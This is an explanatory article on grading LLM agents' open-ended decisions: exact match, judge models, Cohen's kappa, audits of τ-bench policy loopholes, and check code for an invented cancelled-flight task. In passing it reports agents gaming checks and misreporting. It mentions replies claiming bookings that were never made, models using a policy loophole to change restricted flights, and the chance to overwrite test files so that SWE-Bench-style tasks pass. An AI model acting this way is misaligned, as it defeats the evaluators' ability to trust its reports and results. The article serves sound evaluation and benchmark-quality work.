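# Grading open-ended decisions by LLM agents: exact match, judge models and layered designs

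## Agents, decisions and graders: the terms needed

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that turns some of its text into actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund. Companies use agents for customer service, programming, research and office work. Anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know how often it does the job properly, and they usually test this by running it on a set of tasks and grading each run. A *benchmark* is a published set of tasks with its graders.

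Grading is easy when a task has one right result, but many tasks that people give to agents have several. An *open-ended decision* is a choice for which more than one action or answer can be acceptable. For example, a customer whose parcel arrived broken might be happy with either a replacement or a refund, and two competent lawyers will tighten the same clause in different words. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, uses "open-ended" in nearly the same sense, for evaluations with many possible correct responses, often in areas where objective grading criteria are hard to define. The grader is usually program code, a second language model or a mixture of the two.

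### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, defines an agent as a model paired with a *scaffold*, the software that reads actions out of the model's text, carries them out and passes the results back. The definition includes the scaffold because the same model can score quite differently in a different one.

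An agent's actions are *tool calls*. A tool is a named function, and a call supplies its arguments, such as a reservation number. Some calls only read stored data, and others write, or change it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline whose support agent has six tools that write, including `cancel_reservation` and `send_certificate`, and seven that do not. The agent also gets a policy, a document that sets out what it may do for whom. The tools enforce only part of that policy. A call that uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error, but the cancellation tool does not check whether the customer is entitled to cancel. The policy requires the agent to check that before calling the tool. An agent can therefore make a *forbidden write*, a change to stored data that the rules do not allow, without getting an error.

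An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from the request to the end. Its *trajectory* is the record of every message, tool call and tool result. The *final state* is what the database, files or website contain when the episode ends. Other writers call an episode a trial or a rollout, and a trajectory a transcript or a trace.

### A cancelled flight

An invented case, loosely modelled on τ-bench's airline, will make the rest easier to follow. An airline has cancelled a traveller's Friday morning flight from Boston to Washington, and the traveller asks a support agent to put things right. The agent may refund the booking or move it to another flight, once the traveller agrees. For insured customers it may add a voucher of up to $200. A good episode meets six requirements:

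1. The database records exactly one refund or rebooking.
2. No other record changes, apart from a voucher that the rules permit.
3. Any voucher is within the $200 limit and goes to an insured customer.
4. The traveller agreed before the agent made the change.
5. The option suits the needs the traveller stated.
6. The agent's reply describes truly what it did.

Suppose the traveller is insured and says she has to be at a wedding in Washington at noon on Saturday. In one episode, the agent searches for flights and offers her a seat on Friday evening. She accepts, and the agent moves the booking and confirms the new departure time. In another episode, the agent offers her the same seat or a refund. She says she would rather have the refund and take Friday's train, and asks whether the airline can do anything for the trouble. The agent looks up her insurance and proposes a refund with a $150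 voucher. She accepts, and the agent issues both and tells her it has done so.

Both episodes meet all six requirements, and a sensible supervisor would approve either. However, the first leaves an active reservation on a new flight, while the second leaves a cancelled reservation, a refund and a voucher, and the two closing messages share almost no wording. Not every outcome is acceptable, though. A rebooking for Sunday, agreed and honestly reported, would be useless to her, even though it would meet every requirement except the fifth.

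The example is deliberately looser than the τ-bench policy it is modelled on. τ-bench fixes the compensation for a cancelled flight at $100 per passenger, while the invented airline lets the agent choose the amount.

### The answer, the final state and the path

A *grader* takes part of what an episode left behind, often along with a stored reference, and returns a verdict, which may be a pass, a fail or a number. Krsteski and colleagues write this as rᵢ = vᵢ(τ), where τ is the episode, vᵢ is one grading procedure and rᵢ is its result. A task can have several procedures, and a scoring rule f then combines their results into one verdict on the episode, S = f(r₁, …, r_N). In one legal benchmark in their collection, a single task yields between 23 and 194 results. The flight task would have at least six, and the simplest scoring rule would pass the episode only if all of them were positive.

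The grader can look at the *answer* (what the agent told the user), the *final state* of the environment, and the *path* (the steps the agent took and their order). *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, likewise has separate checks for the agent's output, the files it created and a log of its actions.

The three can be inconsistent with each other. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. A grader given only the answer won't detect that the reservation is missing, and one given only the final state can't tell whether the agent lied about it. A grader needs both the answer and the final state to test the sixth requirement of the flight task.

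Consent is harder still to check, because the reservation doesn't record whether the traveller said yes. If the agent moves her to the Friday evening flight and asks afterwards, the reservation looks exactly as it does in the good episode, and only the path shows the difference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, τ-bench, which grades the final database and looks for certain required strings in the replies. An agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. Between 8 and 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy in some latent way even when the final state was correct.

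However, much of the path is irrelevant. It shouldn't matter whether the agent searched for flights twice or five times, and a grader that required one particular sequence of steps would reject good work.

### Code, judges and their errors

The strictest kind of grading is *exact match*. The benchmark stores a *gold answer*, which may be a piece of text, a list of actions or a whole final state, and the episode passes only if the agent's result equals it. If the gold answer for the wedding traveller is the rebooking to Friday evening, exact match on the final state rejects the refund episode though nothing was wrong with it, which is a *false fail*. It also accepts the episode in which the agent rebooked her without asking, which is a *false pass*.

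Exact match is one kind of *deterministic check*, a test in code that always gives the same verdict on the same record. Other kinds are less rigid. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for evaluating agents, mentions regular expressions, which search text for a pattern, and checks on state, such as whether a file exists. For the flight task, code could count refunds and rebookings and compare the voucher with 200. Both good episodes would pass these checks. Most current benchmarks use deterministic checks. Of the 30 that Krsteski and colleagues collected, 17 use scripts alone and four use exact match alone.

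Code is poorly suited to grading free text. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that valid outputs can look completely different and mean the same thing. An alternative is a *judge model*, a language model that receives some or all of the record and grades it, a practice also known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a human grader could also apply. A rubric for the flight task might include the criterion "The option the traveller accepted lets her reach Washington before noon on Saturday." Of the 30 benchmarks, six rely on judge models alone, two mix methods, and one uses human graders. A judge can accept a good refund and a good rebooking under the same criterion, but according to Anthropic's summary, it costs more than code, may not return the same verdict twice, and needs calibration against human graders.

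A judge model can also err in ways that code would not. Im describes a real episode in which a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, which was a forbidden write, and the conversation ended politely. The judge gave the episode a false pass, while the comparison with the gold state (a *test oracle* in software testing) failed it.

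Sometimes it is unclear whether a grader's verdict is wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the stored solution. Anthropic treats the model's solution as the better one, but an airline that never intended the loophole might consider the fail correct. Calling a verdict a false fail requires a definition of a good episode, and the written policy did not fully provide one here.

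The *verifiability* of a task and its grader is how far code can determine the verdict from recorded facts, so that anyone who repeats the grading gets the same result. The amount of a voucher is highly verifiable because it is a number in a record. Their *expressiveness* is how much of what makes a real decision good or bad they can represent. The flight task would be less expressive if the traveller had no wedding to reach, because a rebooking for Sunday would then be as good as any other.

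### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Finding out how often a grader errs requires comparing its verdicts with those of people who know the job. In an invented example, an experienced supervisor labels 100 flight episodes as good or bad, and a judge model grades the same 100.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor: good** | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| **Supervisor: bad** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
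| **Total** | 96 | 4 | 100 |

If the supervisor is right, the judge has made eight false passes and two false fails. *Raw agreement* is the share of episodes on which the judge and supervisor agree, here (88 + 2) / 100, or 0.90. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because 90 of the 100 episodes are good and a judge that passed every episode unread would also score 0.90.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, give the formula as

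κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To get pₑ, imagine that the supervisor and the judge each keep their own overall pass rate but hand out the verdicts at random. Both would then pass an episode with probability 0.90 × 0.96 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.04, which makes 0.868 in all. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

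In the guide's example, two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, so their raw agreement is only 0.85, but their kappa is 0.69. One called six traces abnormal and the other nine, so neither could have matched the other well by saying "normal" every time.

Where one category is rare, Vanbelle and colleagues also recommend measuring agreement on that category separately. The measure is twice the number of cases that both raters put in the category, divided by the sum of their two totals for it. For the bad flight episodes this is 2 × 2 / (10 + 4), or 0.29, against 0.95 for the good ones. Machine-learning papers call the same quantity the F₁ score. Kappa alone also does not show the direction of the errors. If the two sets of verdicts were swapped, so that the supervisor called 96 episodes good and the judge passed only 90, kappa would still be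 0.24, although the judge would now make two false passes and eight false fails. The four counts do show the direction, so they are worth printing.

Published cut-offs for kappa are conventions, and a better yardstick is the level of agreement among qualified people. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, accepts a judge model only if its kappa with the experts' majority view is at least as high as the experts' average kappa among themselves, and its F₁ on failed items is at least 0.80. On 190 verdicts that four planners had also given, the chosen judge reached a kappa of 0.54, compared with the planners' average of 0.43, and an F₁ of 0.82. A kappa of 0.54 might look mediocre in isolation, but it looks reasonable beside the planners' average. The comparison favours the judge somewhat, because a majority vote cancels out individual errors and is therefore easier to agree with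 than any one planner.

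## Settling what counts as a correct decision

Comparing a grader with an experienced supervisor only works if the supervisor can tell a good episode from a bad one, and sometimes the rules don't settle which is which. Grading against a gold answer hides this problem because, as Im notes, it always returns a verdict, valid or not. The first step in building a grader is therefore to check whether the rules the agent works under determine one right action for each task.

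### One right action, several, or a wrong gold answer

Tasks often have only one correct decision. In one τ-bench task, a passenger asks to move a trip to the next day on the same flight numbers. Only one set of flights fits, so exact match on the booking is a fair test.

In other tasks, several actions are acceptable. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and published a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. In one task, the original gold answer was a booking with no checked bags, although a booking with three free bags also complied with the policy.

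A gold answer can also contradict the rules. In a retail task, a customer receives a broken office chair and asks for another of the same model. The store's policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, such as another colour, but the gold answer is to exchange the chair for an identical one. An agent that follows the policy and refuses the exchange therefore fails the task.

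The airline in the wedding example deliberately gives its agents discretion to choose between a refund and a rebooking, so a grader should accept either. But two actions can also seem acceptable because a badly drafted rule has two readings, each of which allows only one action. In that case the airline probably wants one particular action but has not written down which.

People can disagree about which case a task belongs to. In τ-bench's airline policy, when a customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel, the agent may offer a certificate of $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original gold answers included a certificate even when an eligible customer complained but kept the booking. Cuadron and colleagues judged this an error, since the customer had changed nothing. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*,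 hold that the gold answers express what the airline wants and the policy text is faulty. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers both readings defensible. Human annotators often disagree about policy compliance too, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide.

### Cao's audit of τ²-bench

Cao, a researcher at the travel technology company Amadeus, audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench in two stages. The clause review came first and ignored the agents' runs. Cao put four tests to each clause:

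- Scope: does the clause cover this situation, or is it silent?
- Boundary: does it address edge cases, such as a customer who declines an offer?
- Composition: when other clauses also apply, do they combine in only one way?
- Assumption: does it rely on something that nobody has stated?

A clause that failed any test was a candidate *loophole*, Cao's word for a point where a competent agent could use the text to justify more than one action.

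Cao then reviewed failed runs. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a specific clause, that clause was ambiguous or did not cover the situation, and a competent human agent could have defended the same decision. Cao excluded plain procedural mistakes, failures caused by the simulated customer going off script, and tasks whose gold answer was not supported by any reading of the policy.

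The audit sorts gaps into five kinds.

| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Example from the airline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy is silent on the situation | May an agent cancel and rebook a trip that it may not modify? |
| Silent on an edge | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary case | If the price difference is zero, must the customer still give a payment method? |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance | Does "health or weather" limit who may cancel, or only who gets a refund? |
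| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines | "Within the last 24 hours", counted from when? |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether an agent may apply them in sequence | After a cabin upgrade, may the agent change the flights of a former basic-economy booking? |

Cao found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. None involves conflicting clauses. The table's only example of conflicting clauses, the insurance question, came from a task whose gold answer Cao judged wrong under any reading.

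GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Five of the airline loopholes affected seven tasks.

| Airline pass rate | 7 affected tasks | 43 other tasks | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Removing the seven tasks raises GPT-5's total from 60.0% to 64.5% and the other two models' totals by less than a point each, so GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 points to 16.2. The models were also less consistent on those seven tasks. The variance of a model's four pass-or-fail results on a task averaged 0.110 for the seven and 0.068 for the rest. If every set of four had split evenly between pass and fail, the average would be 0.25.

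### Upgrading a ticket in order to change the flight

Task 32 contains a compositional ambiguity. The customer has a basic economy booking for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. He is willing to upgrade to economy if the agent tells him his ticket is basic economy. One policy clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Another lets the holder of any ticket, including basic economy, switch cabin "without changing the flights". An agent could therefore upgrade the cabin, leave the flights alone, and then change the flights on the resulting economy booking. Each step complies on its own, but the policy doesn't address whether a ticket sold as basic economy keeps that status after an upgrade, which determines whether the sequence complies.

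The gold answer takes the two steps. All three models noticed this route. GPT-5 and Mistral treated it as permitted, while Kimi held that the restriction still applied after the upgrade. Only one of the 12 runs passed. In three of the failures, one per model, the agent changed the cabin and the flights in a single call. Cao counts this as reaching the gold final state by another path, although a single call is what the words "without changing the flights" most clearly rule out.

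The same clauses apply in Task 45, but the gold answer is the opposite. A customer with a basic-economy ticket and a family emergency asks for a refund, then for a different flight, and the agent should refuse both. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade route once and failed the task because of it. An agent that consistently applied either reading of the clauses would fail one of the two tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 also found this route. Its developer, Anthropic, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, but in the model's system card, a technical report published with the release, it describes the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent".

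### Why the retail tasks were unaffected

Neither of the two retail loopholes affected a task. For example, the retail policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying its items. This never comes up in practice because modifying the items changes the order's status, and the tools then reject further changes. The airline's tools, by contrast, leave the agent to check eligibility, and a reservation keeps its status after a change, so an agent can make several changes in a row.

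Cao proposes that an ambiguity distorts scores only when the policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. This is plausible, but the airline policy is both more complex and less strictly enforced than the retail policy, and Cao acknowledges that the effects of complexity and enforcement cannot be separated using only two domains.

The retail tasks were also free of ambiguity but not of other problems. Besides the broken chair task, Choi and colleagues list two more in which the gold answer is an exchange for the identical item. The tools accept this exchange, so they did not prevent the conflict.

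### Ambiguity or difficulty?

Cao argues that ambiguity, not difficulty, lowered the scores. The main argument is that GPT-5, the strongest model on the other tasks, had the largest drop in score on the affected ones, whereas difficulty should lower the strongest model's score least. This doesn't follow, because if the seven tasks were too hard for all three models, all three would score about equally badly, and the model with the highest score elsewhere would drop the most. GPT-5 did come last on the affected tasks, but by a small margin, with nine passes in 28 runs against ten for Mistral and 12 for Kimi.

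The sample is also small. For Kimi and Mistral, the gap of about five points amounts to fewer than two runs. GPT-5's gap is much larger, but its results on the seven tasks range from no passes to four out of four, so their average has a standard error of about 14 points. Cao looked for affected tasks among the failures, which widens the gap further because every affected task had at least one failed run, while the other 43 could include tasks that no run failed.

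Some failures on the affected tasks were unrelated to the policy's wording. Seven of Kimi's 16 failed runs stopped early because of tool errors or missing data. Mistral twice offered compensation based on a customer's false claim to be a gold member.

The individual runs support Cao better than the averages do. In one run, GPT-5 read the compensation rule strictly, changed the customer's flights so that the rule would apply, and issued a certificate for the same $150 as in the gold answer. The run still failed because the gold final state had no flight change.

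A stronger test keeps the tasks the same and changes the wording of the policy. Choi and colleagues wrote 21 new airline tasks around three faults in the policy and ran Gemini 3 Pro on them. It passed 1% of the time with the original policy and 90% with written clarifications. On the original tasks, its score only rose from 66% to 68%. So the model was capable of doing the new tasks. However, the experiment doesn't show that the old wording was ambiguous, because the clarifications spell out the gold reading. If the old rule had been clear and the model had followed it correctly, but the gold answers contradicted it, reversing the rule to match those answers would have raised the score just as much.

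Corrections to the benchmark also change how models compare. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 70% each on the original airline tasks. On Anthropic's corrected version, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. After corrections by Cuadron and colleagues, GPT-5 went from last of three models, at 45.3%, to first, at 78.9%. Both sets of corrections fixed wrong gold answers and other faults as well as ambiguity, so these results cannot show how much ambiguity alone affects scores. They support Cao's broader point that faulty tasks can hide real differences between models.

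### What the τ³-bench revisions fixed

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections to the older tasks, many from Amazon's audit and some from Anthropic. Cao compared the task files before and after and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones. A random pick of 29 tasks would have had a 1.6% chance of including all seven.

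The maintainers edited the customers' instructions and the gold answers but left both policies unchanged. The customer in Task 32 now asks for the upgrade first and the flight change afterwards, and the customer in Task 45 refuses any upgrade. The two results are compatible, although Cao sees them as opposite answers to one question, because a rule that allowed the upgrade route only at the customer's request would produce both. Cao recommends adding such a rule. The revisions don't settle what an agent should do for a customer who would gladly upgrade but hasn't thought of it, as in the original Task 32.

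In the two tasks about compensation for a delay, the customer now declines to change or cancel, and the gold answer no longer includes a certificate. This adopts the strict reading, but the policy still doesn't state it, so someone writing a new task could easily adopt the lenient one again. New tasks could also reopen such questions because many possible violations of the airline policy are still untested. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which applies quality metrics to tests for conversational agents, puts τ³-bench's coverage of them at only 0.31 to 0.46.

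### Choosing a remedy

If the gold answer contradicts a rule that the organisation stands by, the remedy is to correct the gold answer. If a rule is ambiguous, clarifying it is usually best, because one sentence settles the question for every task, including future ones. When Anthropic added a statement that the airline intended to prevent modifications by any path, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. New wording also needs testing, because a change that fixes one task can break another. In one of Choi and colleagues' runs, a broader reading of the insurance clause fixed one task but then led the agent to approve an ineligible cancellation in another.

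A task that leaves the agent discretion can have several gold answers. τ-Bench Verified stores lists of acceptable action sequences. One task accepts the same upgrade, passenger change and baggage update in any of three orders, and another allows zero, three, six or nine bags. Lists become unmanageable when there are many acceptable choices. The voucher in the wedding example could be any amount up to $200, so its grader needs a condition instead. Cao also recommends accepting several outcomes where a policy is underspecified. This is fair to the agent, but a task that accepts both readings of a rule no longer tests whether agents follow it.

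Making a request more specific helps when the request itself is vague. Cuadron and colleagues found too little detail in 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail ones. In one example, a customer with two credit cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", and the benchmark accepts only one of them. τ³-bench uses more specific requests to avoid unclear rules, but this fixes only the one task and comes close to rewriting it to suit its checker.

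Dropping a faulty task is the quickest remedy. The benchmark page on Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists 26 tasks in the cleaned airline set; the other 24 of the original 50 had known faults. With one run per task, dropping those 24 raises the standard error of a 60% score from about 7 percentage points to about 10, and leaves untested any rule that only they exercised. Repairing faulty tasks can make them usable again. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, revised 28 tasks in May, and several that no model had solved became solvable.

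### An acceptance contract for the cancelled flight

An *acceptance contract* records these decisions before anyone writes the grader. It lists what the agent must do, what it must not do and what it is free to choose.

Cao's four tests expose gaps in the invented airline's rules. The rules leave unclear whether the $200 limit is per passenger or per booking (boundary), what the agent should do if the traveller accepts neither option (scope), whether it may rebook her and then refund the new booking (composition), and what counts as agreement (assumption). Suppose the airline answers that the limit is per booking, that the agent should change nothing if she accepts neither option, that it may rebook or refund but not both, and that agreement means an explicit yes to a described option. The second answer amends the requirement that the database always record one refund or rebooking.

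| | Required | Forbidden | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | One refund or one rebooking, or no change if the traveller accepts neither | Both a refund and a rebooking; a change to any other record, apart from a permitted voucher | Which of the two; whether to offer one or both |
| Voucher | Nothing | More than $200 per booking; any voucher for an uninsured customer | Whether to offer one; any amount up to the limit |
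| Consent | An explicit yes to the described option before the change | Acting first and asking afterwards; treating a complaint as a yes | The wording of the question |
| Traveller's needs | A new flight that reaches Washington before noon on Saturday, unless she chooses a refund | A later flight, even if she accepts it | Which suitable flight |
| Reply | A true account of the change and any voucher | Reporting an action that the database does not show | Wording, tone and length |
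| Searches | Nothing | Nothing | Their number and order |

If an episode includes conduct that the contract doesn't cover, the airline's policy owner decides whether it is correct, adds a line to the contract and has every episode regraded. Before anyone writes a grading check, two people should separately apply the contract to four episodes: the agreed rebooking to Friday evening, the refund with a $150 voucher, the agreed rebooking to Sunday, and the Friday rebooking made without asking. Both should pass the first two and fail the last two. If they don't, the contract needs another line.

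## Writing deterministic checks, from exact match to database state

Bookings, refunds and vouchers are records in a database, so code can check a large part of the acceptance contract. The main choice is how much variation each check should tolerate, because a check that is too strict fails good episodes and one that is too loose passes bad ones.

### Checks on the agent's answer

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum, and 812 tasks for agents to carry out on them. When a task is to find information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a gold answer.

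The strictest comparison is a *whole-string match*, which passes only an identical answer. WebArena uses it for questions with one short answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. "Samantha Jones" passes, but "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails, though it is just as correct. The usual remedy is to tell the agent which format to use. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a harder set of tasks on the same websites, adds instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words." *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a true failure if the agent ignores the format the task specified.

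A *substring match* passes any answer that contains the gold text. When a WebArena task asks for a customer's name and email address, any answer that contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" passes. A correct answer can still fail if it spells the text differently. The check for one task, which asks for a meeting notice, looked for "Dec 15th" and failed notices dated "December 15th" until *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a web agent, corrected it. Bad answers can also pass, because "It is not Sean Miller" contains the right name, and so does a reply that copies out the whole customer list.

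A *normalised* comparison converts both texts to a standard form first, and a *typed* comparison reads them as numbers, dates or durations. Once the code parses dates, "Dec 15th" and "December 15th" are equal. Normalising can discard too much, though. Code that strips all punctuation turns both $150 and $1.50 into 150, so it would accept either for the other. The gold answer also needs the right type, because in Python the number 3 does not equal the text "3". Princeton HAL gives type errors in the expected values as one reason for dropping airline tasks from τ-bench.

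A *set comparison* ignores order, so a task that asks for three products can accept them in any order. But it also ignores repetition, so the code has to count items to tell two refunds of the same booking from one. Ties are another problem. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, runs the agent's query and a gold query and compares the results. One question asks for the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues consider both queries correct, but their results don't match.

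*Token overlap* scores an answer by how many words it shares with the gold answer, and passes it if the score reaches a threshold. The score is often F₁, here twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the gold answer is "The traveller is entitled to a refund" and the threshold is 0.8. "A refund is what the traveller is entitled to" is correct and passes with 14/16, or 0.88. "The traveller is not entitled to a refund" means the opposite but also passes, with 14/15, or 0.93. "She can have her money back" is correct but scores 0 and fails. No threshold would pass both correct answers and fail the wrong one, so token overlap is a poor way to grade decisions.

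WebArena also has a comparison named `fuzzy_match`, which uses GPT-4 to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. This is a judge model rather than a deterministic check, and it makes mistakes. In one task, the gold answer was a total travel time of 63 minutes. An agent reported two legs of 45 and 8 minutes, which total 53, and the judge accepted the answer.

### Checks on the final state

A *final-state comparison* grades what the agent changed, regardless of the steps it took. τ-bench compares the whole database with the one that the gold actions would produce. An agent can search in any order, or correct a mistake along the way, and still pass.

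The comparison fails an agent whose harmless choice differs from the one in the gold answer, as with the customer who had two credit cards. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that some tasks still had this flaw after earlier corrections. They judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid, for this and other reasons. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 runs in the original version and 14 of 18 in theirs. The model did worse in Japanese than in English on the other 41 airline tasks, so the change of language doesn't explain the gain.

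WebArena compares only the part of the state that the task concerns. A *locator*, a short piece of code, fetches one item, such as the newest forum post, and the grader then checks that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC". The agent can word the rest of the post as it likes, but the check won't detect whether it also deleted someone else's post. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Some of OSWorld's locators also pointed at live websites. By 2025, changes to those sites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

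A grader can combine the two approaches by comparing the whole database but allowing certain records to vary, as the code below does for the cancelled flight.

### Required and forbidden actions

Some rules concern the steps an agent takes, such as a bank's rule that staff must verify a caller's identity before changing an account. The grader can check these by searching the log for required and forbidden tool calls. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark code from the UK's AI Security Institute, requires both correct tool calls and a matching final state for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

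A log records what an agent attempted, which may differ from what happened. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the data from the delay. The original check only looked for a SLEEP command in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. A check for forbidden actions may instead penalize an agent for an action that never took effect. If the agent requests a forbidden refund and the tool refuses, the log contains the call but no money has moved. The acceptance contract should state whether an attempt counts as a violation.

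Requiring one particular action also excludes other ways of doing the same thing, so it is a fair test only if the rules demand that action. WebArena Verified, an audited revision of WebArena, recognised a new forum post by the request that a browser sends when someone submits the form. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that calls a website's functions directly instead of clicking through the benchmark's browser. The agent could create the right post and still fail, so they graded it on the resulting state of the website.

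### Executable tests

An *executable test* runs what the agent produced, usually a program, and checks how it behaves. It allows the most variation, because two programs that share no lines can both pass.

Tests can miss bugs that appear only on inputs nobody thought to test. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs and grades them with the software project's own tests. In one task, a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, mishandles missing values. One agent's fix dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the two columns then had different lengths. The fix passed because the test data was missing x and y values in the same rows, so the lengths always matched. It would raise an error on data with a gap in only one column.

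Tests with random inputs can still miss errors. KernelBench tested GPU programs on random numbers, but varied only the values, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. When Zhu and colleagues added tests for these, they found the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Tests can also contradict the instructions. One Terminal-Bench task called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

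### Code for the cancelled flight

Code can check the first three requirements for the cancelled flight: the refund or rebooking, changes to other records, and the voucher. Suppose the airline's database adds a row to a transaction table for every refund, rebooking and voucher, whichever tool the agent used. The grader copies the database before and after the episode.

```
function check(before, after, booking):
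    new      = transactions in after that are not in before
    moves    = those in new of kind "refund" or "rebooking"
    vouchers = those in new of kind "voucher"
```

    # 1. Exactly one refund or rebooking
    if count(moves) == 0:      r1 = UNDECIDED
    else if count(moves) == 1: r1 = PASS
    else:                      r1 = FAIL

    # 2. No other record changed
    expected = copy of before
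    for each t in new, in order:
        if t is in moves or vouchers, and t.booking == booking:
            apply(t, expected)
    r2 = PASS if expected == after, else FAIL

    # 3. Voucher within the limit, for insured customers only
    total = sum of all vouchers on this booking in after
    if count(vouchers) == 0:                            r3 = PASS
    else if before.customer.insured and total <= 200:   r3 = PASS
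    else:                                               r3 = FAIL

    return r1, r2, r3
```

The function `apply` makes every change that a correct transaction of that kind should make. For a refund, it cancels the reservation, frees the seat and returns the fare. The code therefore computes the expected database state from the agent's own choice, whereas τ-bench computes it from a stored choice. If the agent refunded the wrong amount or changed another customer's booking, `expected` and `after` differ and the second requirement fails. The comparison has to skip fields that vary from run to run, such as timestamps.

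The agreed rebooking to Friday evening, which produces one rebooking and no voucher, passes all three requirements, as does the refund with a $150 voucher. An agent that rebooks the traveller and then refunds the new booking fails the first, because the transaction table keeps both rows even though the reservation shows only as cancelled. Two $150 vouchers fail the third, because the code adds them up and the limit applies to the whole booking. The code also reads the customer's insurance from the earlier copy, so an agent can't make her eligible by editing her record.

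If the agent makes no change, the first requirement is undecided. The contract allows making no change when the traveller accepts neither option, but the database doesn't record what she said, so someone or something has to read the conversation. The rebooking to Sunday and the Friday rebooking made without asking also pass all three requirements, so they have to fail on the others.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

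Zhu and colleagues collected many of the errors described above while writing the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a list of questions for people who build or use agent benchmarks. The checklist is based on two conditions. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an episode if and only if the agent succeeded at the task, so a false pass or a false fail violates it. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts violate this condition, however accurate the grader. The questions about substring matching include whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. For final-state checks, one question is whether the gold answer covers every state that a successful agent might reach. A third part of the checklist covers how benchmarks report their results.

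They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. These counts don't reflect how serious the faults were. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, fell short on task validity only because its prompt didn't specify the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, also fell short on task validity, but there an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work if it overwrote the test files with tests that always pass.

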